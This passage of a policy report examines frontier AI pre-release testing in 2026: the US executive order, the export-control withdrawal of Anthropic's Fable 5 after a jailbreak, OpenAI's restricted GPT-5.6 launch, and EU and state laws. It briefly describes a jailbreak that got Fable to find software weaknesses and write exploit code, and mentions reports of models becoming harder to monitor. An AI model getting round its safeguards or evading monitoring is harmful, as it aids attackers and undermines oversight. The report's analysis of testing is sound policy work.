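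The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee answers the economic argument by treating safety as a condition of growth. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but argues that people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. It also thinks Britain could export testing and other forms of AI assurance. The trust argument is reasonable but unproven, since businesses have been adopting AI without a testing law. The committee's stronger argument is that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access or action on a bad result. Reynolds's warning depends on Britain having an access arrangement worth protecting, but the companies can end that arrangement at any time.

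Both sides want international rules, which would make it harder for a company to escape testing by leaving one country. The committee asked for evidence on pursuing a global convention in 2027 alongside domestic law. The government plans to seek agreement abroad first, although Business Quarter reports that it may still introduce protections before the talks end. An agreement would need the United States and China, and the G20 leaders don't meet under British chairmanship until November 2027. Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait that long, according to The Straits Times. He also told MPs that some people in the AI companies thought governments needed to intervene. Before drafting a bill, ministers could ask those companies to say publicly which access duties they would accept under British law. If the companies are sincere, their answers would show how many would leave.

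## The United States in 2026: voluntary review and forced withdrawal

In 2026 the United States, like Britain, had no national law requiring companies to submit their models for testing. An executive order at the start of June called for voluntary cooperation from developers and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But later that month, federal officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch to about 20 customers. Both companies had been giving government testers early access since 2024.

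### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order was partly a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The model could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems on its own, so Anthropic shared it with only 50 organisations, which used it to repair their software. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed a plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its users and the government. Before any order existed, officials were already trying to influence who could use a model.

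The first draft of the order would have given the government 90 days to review a model. President Trump postponed it because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to CBS News. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once officials cut the review period to 30 days. Trump signed the order on 2 June.

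The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers testing in its third section, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's skill at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects classified networks, makes the determination after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. Read strictly, the wording gives the director power over the threshold. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, an essay on a national security law site, interprets it as also covering the designation of individual models. The difference is small in practice because an agency that sets a secret threshold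 largely decides which models are above it.

Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public test would show foreign hackers what American officials worry about.

The order's voluntary framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered, give officials access to a covered model, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. These partners are meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure such as power and payment networks, but the order doesn't set criteria for choosing them or specify what happens if the company and the government disagree about one. NIST's 2024 announcement mentioned no government role in choosing a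 company's customers, so this role was new.

The same section states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits only the powers created by that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves any authority that agencies have under other laws and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The Commerce Department therefore remained free to use export law against a model, and an affected company could not sue based on the disclaimer.

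### What the 30 days are counted from

The government has access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Many summaries, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and S&P Global (2026), wrongly describe the period as running up to public release. The Congressional Research Service describes it correctly, and Just Security explains why the error matters.

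Under the order, a covered model goes first to the government, then to trusted partners and then, possibly, to the public. Only the government's stage has a time limit. If a company gave officials access on 1 March, the order would allow it to give the model to its partners by 31 March at the latest, but it sets no date for public release. If the limit were mistakenly read as applying to public release, ordinary customers could have the model on 31 March.

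Just Security suggests that a government and a developer could limit a model to trusted partners indefinitely. A company that has spent billions on a model would normally resist this, because it needs customers. But releases limited to trusted partners do happen, and within weeks OpenAI went through a version of this against its wishes.

The order also leaves open what happens if the tests aren't finished within the 30 days, or if the testers find a problem and the company disagrees. The Brennan Center concludes that developers could apparently go ahead anyway, but would know they might face retaliation.

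### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block help with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US government and the UK institute spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests.

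Then researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, found a way to make Fable identify weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. The government learned of this, and on Friday 12 June officials called Anthropic.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. Sacks says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* thought the company hadn't taken the request seriously. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never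 refused to fix anything. In both accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal. Fable was still available when a Commerce Department letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

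Officials gave two reasons for the action in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the letter. They cited the jailbreak, and they said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could address the first reason by fixing its filters, but the second would justify delaying any model with similar abilities, however good its safeguards were.

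The published evidence on the jailbreak favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it adds that researchers at the US institute tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and considered both extremely strong. FOX Business reported a more serious charge from the administration, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos through Fable. Officials don't appear to have published any supporting tests.

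Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global, he insisted that it was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of the US institute, which is also part of the department. If the institute's researchers thought the original safeguards were strong, someone must have either overruled them or acted on the government's other reason. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

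Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

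The terms of its return went beyond fixing a filter. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, saw a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to tell it about malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic were to "fail to adhere to its commitments". The Commerce Department thus made one company's cooperation less voluntary by attaching a legal threat to promises that had carried no penalty before. It did this by private letter, without a statute on testing.

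### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had similar trouble with GPT-5.6, which it had been showing to officials for about a month. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that the government now handled such models this way. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

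OpenAI complied and opened a limited preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's wording could mean that it informed the government as a courtesy, but Axios' account implies that the government could refuse a company. OpenAI had expected that it might need to release the model in stages, but not that officials would clear each customer.

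OpenAI publicly objected to this process, writing that it should not become "the long-term default" because it kept useful tools from ordinary customers and the people who defend computer systems. The company also judged that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it had not reached the most serious level on OpenAI's own scale of cyber risk. OpenAI accepted the limits anyway because it thought doing so was the fastest route to a broad release.

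The US institute then carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which covers the end of the restrictions, a White House official objected to the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

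### A framework that the government won't publish

All of this happened before the voluntary framework existed, as OpenAI executives point out in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August, according to a White House official in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

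People briefed on the meeting described some of its contents in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the framework:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the 30-day review, it limits which employees may use the model. The model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who gains access.
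- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This would avoid the trouble the institutes had with the unfinished version of o1 in 2024, but it would leave companies less time to fix any serious problems the testers find.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so the case for testing it beforehand is stronger than for a closed one. Officials may have wanted to avoid slowing American developers of open models while Chinese companies continued to publish theirs, though the reports contain no explanation.

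The White House has chosen not to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" something merely because it is unclassified. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling", according to Forlini. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a company that wasn't at the meeting might have to decide whether to join a scheme it hasn't read.

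In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question mattered in practice for Britain, because the White House had asked companies only weeks before to withhold models from the UK institute. The framework may have contained a rule about this all along, or officials may have improvised the request.

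### Whether export law reaches a hosted model

The Commerce Department's June letter depended on a doubtful reading of export law. Congress gave the executive branch its current powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS applies them through regulations. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

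The law plainly covers a company that ships a controlled machine abroad. It can also cover a company that shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The regulations call this a "deemed export" and treat it as an export to that person's own country. The difficulty is that someone who uses Fable receives neither the model nor its design. The person types a request, Anthropic's computers run the model, and an answer comes back. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

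- **The weights.** These are the best fit, because anyone who has them can run the model. But ordinary users never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign staff at Anthropic, possibly including people needed to fix the fault.
- **The answers.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might qualify, but most answers would not.
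- **Access to the running model.** This is what the letter restricted, and the argument for it is the weakest. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the last of these in more detail. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release either. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

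That exclusion weakens the best reply the government could make, which is that access to a model gives away the technology a little at a time. Anyone who can query a model can collect a huge number of its answers and use them to train a rival, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If the law doesn't treat object code as a release when someone might reverse-engineer it, it's hard to see why ordinary use of a model should count as one because someone might distil it.

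The letter was also weak because it cited a regulation aimed at military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from every country. A letter limited to those countries would have been easier to defend in court, but it would have left Fable available to most of its users, which officials didn't want.

In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that the House doubted existing law covered remote use. That is a fair reading, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already claims.

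The government could not easily have relied on other laws instead. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies American sanctions, covers some cloud services, but Congress barred the president from using it to control "informational materials". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the June order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing in part that this exemption protects Fable's output. A week later the government withdrew the controls, which allowed it to argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, had complied and negotiated rather than sue. That was probably quicker for a company losing customers every day, but it meant that Anthropic didn't test the legal theory in court.

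### What Congress would have to grant

Winning in court would not have given the government a law requiring testing. Export controls can stop a company from serving foreigners, but they don't require it to hand over a model, supply a version with reduced safeguards or answer testers' questions. They also don't cover a release limited to Americans, so Anthropic could have kept Fable running for most of its domestic customers if it had been able to check citizenship reliably.

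The June executive order doesn't fill the gap. Unlike President Biden's 2023 order, it cites no particular statute as the basis for its demands on developers. Just Security argues that a compulsory version would have needed a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked it without one. Courts have also become less willing to read broad powers into a statute's general wording. The Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when giving an agency authority over questions of great economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

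A statute would therefore have to give a named body the power to demand models, define the scope and form of access that the memoranda apparently left open, and provide funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves the technical roles unclear. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible for the benchmark, had lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center.

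Congress could give officials only the power to test models. To let them block a release as well, it would need to set a standard of proof, a deadline, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal. The First Amendment may require similar safeguards. If courts treat a model's output as protected speech, they are likely to insist on clear criteria and prompt decisions, and to make the government prove its case.

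Anthropic has asked for such a law. On the day it lost Fable, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI also planned to press for mandatory evaluations, according to an executive quoted by Politico. Large companies may have mixed motives, since they can afford costly testing more easily than small competitors can. Their support still weakens the idea that any compulsory testing would drive developers away.

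The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, countered in the spring that no new law was needed, because companies could share models with the US institute a few weeks before release, as several already did. The think tank warned that a regulatory choke point, however well meant, would become a political tool for later administrations. The danger was real, but keeping the scheme voluntary did not avert it, because officials found a choke point in export law a few weeks later.

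A new statute wouldn't automatically remove that choke point either. If Congress created a careful testing process without changing export law, officials who disliked a test result could still use that law to restrict the model by letter. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* proposes requiring disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whichever power the government uses. The think tank, which usually sides with Democrats, also wants Congress to be able to overturn restrictions and the executive to have only a temporary power to impose them.

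### Voluntary scheme or de facto licensing

De facto licensing means that companies wait for government approval before release even though no statute requires it. The administration denies that its system works this way, and the order's text supports that denial. Joining the framework is optional, and many companies with less advanced models seem to fall outside it. OpenAI described the June limits as a response to a request.

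A company that refuses a government request can face penalties. Even by Anthropic's own account of the phone calls, officials asked it to take a model down, it didn't do so immediately, and by the evening it faced criminal penalties. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they didn't follow the order's pathway, which makes it hard for officials to call that pathway voluntary.

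The term "de facto" fits OpenAI but is too weak for Anthropic, which was under a formal licence requirement for foreign users from 12 to 30 June. In practice, the requirement stopped everyone from using the models. OpenAI gave up its planned open launch, let officials clear its first customers, and waited for more tests, all within a month of seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

The evidence is thinner after that. Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before announcing it on 21 July, and Forlini's report mentions no restriction on its release. Companies may also have joined the August framework partly because they liked it. Just Security argues that leading developers benefit from being the government's chosen partners, because the arrangement lends them authority and puts smaller rivals at a disadvantage. Willing cooperation wouldn't be licensing.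 But the companies joined after Kessler's warning, and while the terms remain secret, outsiders can't tell how much of their cooperation was willing and how much came from fear.

It is doubtful whether the US approvals amount to a licensing "system", which would ordinarily have an application, published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government oversight of dangerous models but calls this version the worst kind, because officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approvals as "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The US institute had been testing frontier models for nearly two years, so Khan's further complaint that there had been no preparatory work goes too far, but there was no agreed process for turning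 the institute's findings into a decision.

The lack of rules makes abuse possible. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders could not rule it out because the criteria and the list of partners are secret. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June controls.

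Some critics therefore suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later count against this, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and still couldn't launch freely. But politics may explain why Anthropic received a threat of prosecution and OpenAI received a request.

### What passed from the 2024 agreements into the new system

The table compares the testing arrangements of 2024 with those that followed the June order. Some entries for 2026 are based on press accounts of the framework.

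| Matter | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who leads | The US institute, working with the UK institute | The NSA determines the threshold; the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency design the process; NIST is only consulted |
| Subject of the tests | Biology, cyberattacks, AI development and, for one model, safeguards | Cyber capabilities, in the order's text |
| Models covered | "Major" new models, with no public definition | Closed models above a classified threshold |
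| Early customers | No announced government role | The company and the government choose them together |
| Publication | Joint technical reports on two models | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework |
| Consequence of a bad result | The company decides | None in the order, but the Commerce Department used export law |

The access procedure carried over most fully. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its models and their safeguards, and to send engineers to work beside the testers. It says these promises build on "nearly two years" of testing with American agencies. OpenAI did much the same in July, when it kept experts in Washington. The habits that made this possible, such as sharing an unreleased model and discussing its weak points, came from the voluntary period.

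The institute's testers were also still useful. They examined GPT-5.6 before its public release and both sets of Fable safeguards, although the order gave NIST only a consultative role. In the week of Fable's launch, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that a directive had curbed the institute. Within a month the administration was relying on the institute's staff to get GPT-5.6 to market, since a government has few other people to ask when it wants to test a frontier model quickly.

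Authority over what the tests mean moved to other parts of the government. The NSA took over the threshold, White House offices negotiated the launch of GPT-5.6, and BIS supplied the penalty. The Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury, which appears to be filling a gap in leadership, has the expertise to direct such work. Security agencies know, as the institute did not, which weaknesses foreign hackers are exploiting and which government systems are exposed. But the order defines covered frontier models only by their cyber skills. A model that was unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, though the institutes had tested for biological risks in 2024.

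Public reporting ended with the move. In 2024 anyone could read the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, along with the testers' doubts about those scores. In 2026 the government published no comparable report when it withdrew a commercial product with hundreds of millions of users, so customers had to rely on Anthropic's description of the fault.

Anthropic's earlier cooperation did not protect it from having to withdraw its models. It had signed a memorandum in 2024, submitted Fable to government testers before launch, and spent about ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the June order. None of this obliged the government to do anything. As far as the public record shows, the 2024 memoranda gave the institute access without promising that a tested model could stay on the market. The institute also could not have bound BIS or the White House.

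Cooperation may have shortened the dispute. Anthropic's engineers already knew the institute's testers, who could judge the new filter against the old one, and Fable was back in less than three weeks. OpenAI, which had kept officials informed since before Anthropic's withdrawal, fared better. It avoided a formal order and never had to withdraw a product people were using. But it also had a better relationship with the administration and hadn't yet released its model when officials intervened, so its easier treatment is weak evidence that cooperation helps.

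Both companies would have been safer under a rule letting a model that passes its tests stay on sale unless the government produces new evidence of serious danger. The Amazon report may or may not have met that standard, but officials would have had to show the evidence to Anthropic and, if challenged, to a judge. Developers therefore have their own reason to want a statute, which can bind the whole government to such a rule in a way that a memorandum with a testing institute cannot.

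## What became binding in Europe and the American states

Of the laws that Europe and the American states have passed, only the European Union's AI Act lets a public body demand access to a frontier model and test it. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, and Illinois will also require them to hire auditors. None of the four laws requires government testing before release, the main thing OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to allow in 2024.

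### What Brussels can demand

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

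The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Christoph (2026) describes three escalating powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information, such as a company's own reports on a model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model. Under Article 93, it can order the company to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

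The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The office can test a model when the answers to its information requests don't show whether the company is complying. It can also test to investigate systemic risks across the EU, "in particular" after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. The words "in particular" mean it needn't wait for an alert. It must first consult a board of national representatives, and its request for access must include the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

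The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows much broader access than the institutes are known to have obtained by agreement. The Commission can demand the source code, access to the computers that run the model, and the model's weights, which the companies refused to give British officials. Its access can extend to everything the company's own employees have. It can set minimum standards for speed and response time, and the company must ensure that no technical limit seriously hinders the test. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what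 the testers did.

The regulation doesn't mention versions of a model with reduced safeguards. If a company's staff already use such a version, officials could probably get it as part of employee-level access. If none exists, the Commission would have to argue that the safeguards hinder the test, or obtain the weights and try to remove the safeguards itself.

Companies get protections that no published access agreement contains. Before the Commission fines a company, it must present preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can then see the documents behind the findings, with other firms' secrets redacted. A few outside lawyers and technical experts engaged by the company can normally see the full documents, as long as they don't pass the contents on to the company. This arrangement comes close to providing the independent reviewer that compulsory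 testing would need. But the right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, so if officials file their test transcripts as internal, even the outside experts may not see them.

Under Article 93, when the office raises a systemic risk with a company, the company can also offer commitments to address it, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had a similar effect, but it relied on a doubtful reading of export law, while the Commission would be using a procedure legislators wrote for this purpose.

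### Whether the Commission can test before release

Accounts conflict on how the EU AI Act treats models before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before they reach the European market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times finding that the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release.

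The exemption concerns what companies do in their own laboratories, so it doesn't directly determine what the Commission may do. Article 92 sets no earliest or latest date for an evaluation. But the Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, and a developer that had never done so would have good grounds for refusing access to an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a weaker case, because they already sell models in Europe. The Commission's 2025 guidelines would also strengthen its position, because they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. No court has ruled on the question.

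Even on the reading that favours the Commission, testing before release would be an exception. The office would need one of its two grounds and would have to consult the board in the weeks before a launch. Under the 2024 memoranda, by contrast, each major new model was normally expected to go to the testers.

The Commission may find it easier to block a release than to test one. Under the implementing regulation, it can order urgent interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. A missing safety report might count as the breach, but officials would still need separate evidence of the danger.

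Most outside testing before release in Europe will depend on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Signatories are supposed to complete a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, so the evaluators should normally see the model before release.

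A company can skip the outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, under criteria in the Code, as one the company has already assessed. The second is when the company searches early, can't find anyone qualified, and tells the AI Office. The second exception was sensible when few organisations could do this work, but it gives a company little reason to help increase the supply of testers.

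The company picks the evaluators, and the Code doesn't require a public body to take part. Google could have satisfied it for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the three private groups it eventually named, if they had done their work before the release. Signing is also optional. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, and Christoph notes that it can expect more information requests, so the Code has more force than the Seoul commitments did.

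### The first months of enforcement

The EU gave itself a fixed period to practise oversight before enforcement. Duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. In between, its staff worked with companies informally. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, calls the approach in that period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. British ministers also started with cooperation and planned to legislate later, but they never set a deadline for ending the voluntary period.

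The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators argued in it that late technical standards had made compliance harder than expected. According to a legal summary by Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova, the regulation postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 and strengthened the AI Office. Christoph, writing while the proposal was still under negotiation, found that it did not change the powers over general-purpose models. It also gave the office sole supervision of products that a developer builds on its own model, which adds to the work of a small staff.

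The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). It describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency.

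The office then faced a harder case in the Hugging Face hack and the incidents Anthropic had reported. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told companies to fix their own problems and pointed out that Brussels could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. By mid-October the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, monitoring and external evaluation, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

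In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about the number of incidents, their effects in Europe, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the office can't judge from the answers whether the companies are complying, it will have its first ground for an evaluation under Article 92. It doesn't appear to have ordered an evaluation or fined a model developer by early December. Three civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission went on to evaluations, market removal and fines.

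The AI Office may hesitate for practical reasons. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety. The UK institute has a much larger technical staff, and needs it even for tests that companies help to run. A disputed evaluation would take more people, because lawyers would be involved and no company engineer would help explain why a tool wasn't working. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

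The Commission also has political reasons to avoid testing models. In July, after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences. Apart from Mistral's, almost any frontier model the Commission could test comes from an American or Chinese company. A legal right to test is more secure than the UK institute's informal access, which the White House interrupted with a request, but officials who fear retaliation may not use that right.

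### Three state laws about disclosure

**California's SB 53** took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They also send that office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

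The duty to report on outside evaluators makes one of the Seoul commitments law and adds a deadline it lacked, the day of release. Google might still have argued that it could delay this report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the law excludes models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, and Google had labelled that release "experimental". But anyone could use the model, so the argument would have been hard to win.

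California still doesn't require outside testing, and a company may report that its model had none. The state receives reports but can't ask for the model itself, so an official who doubts a company's account of its tests can't repeat them. The law does prohibit false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general can sue if an employee or an accident later reveals that a company made one.

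New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, an article in the trade publication The Paypers (2026), reports that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to publish frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has opened registration for the companies the law covers. This will give regulators a list of developers, a modest but useful start for any later inspection scheme.

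The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although it left them to judge whether a model posed that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

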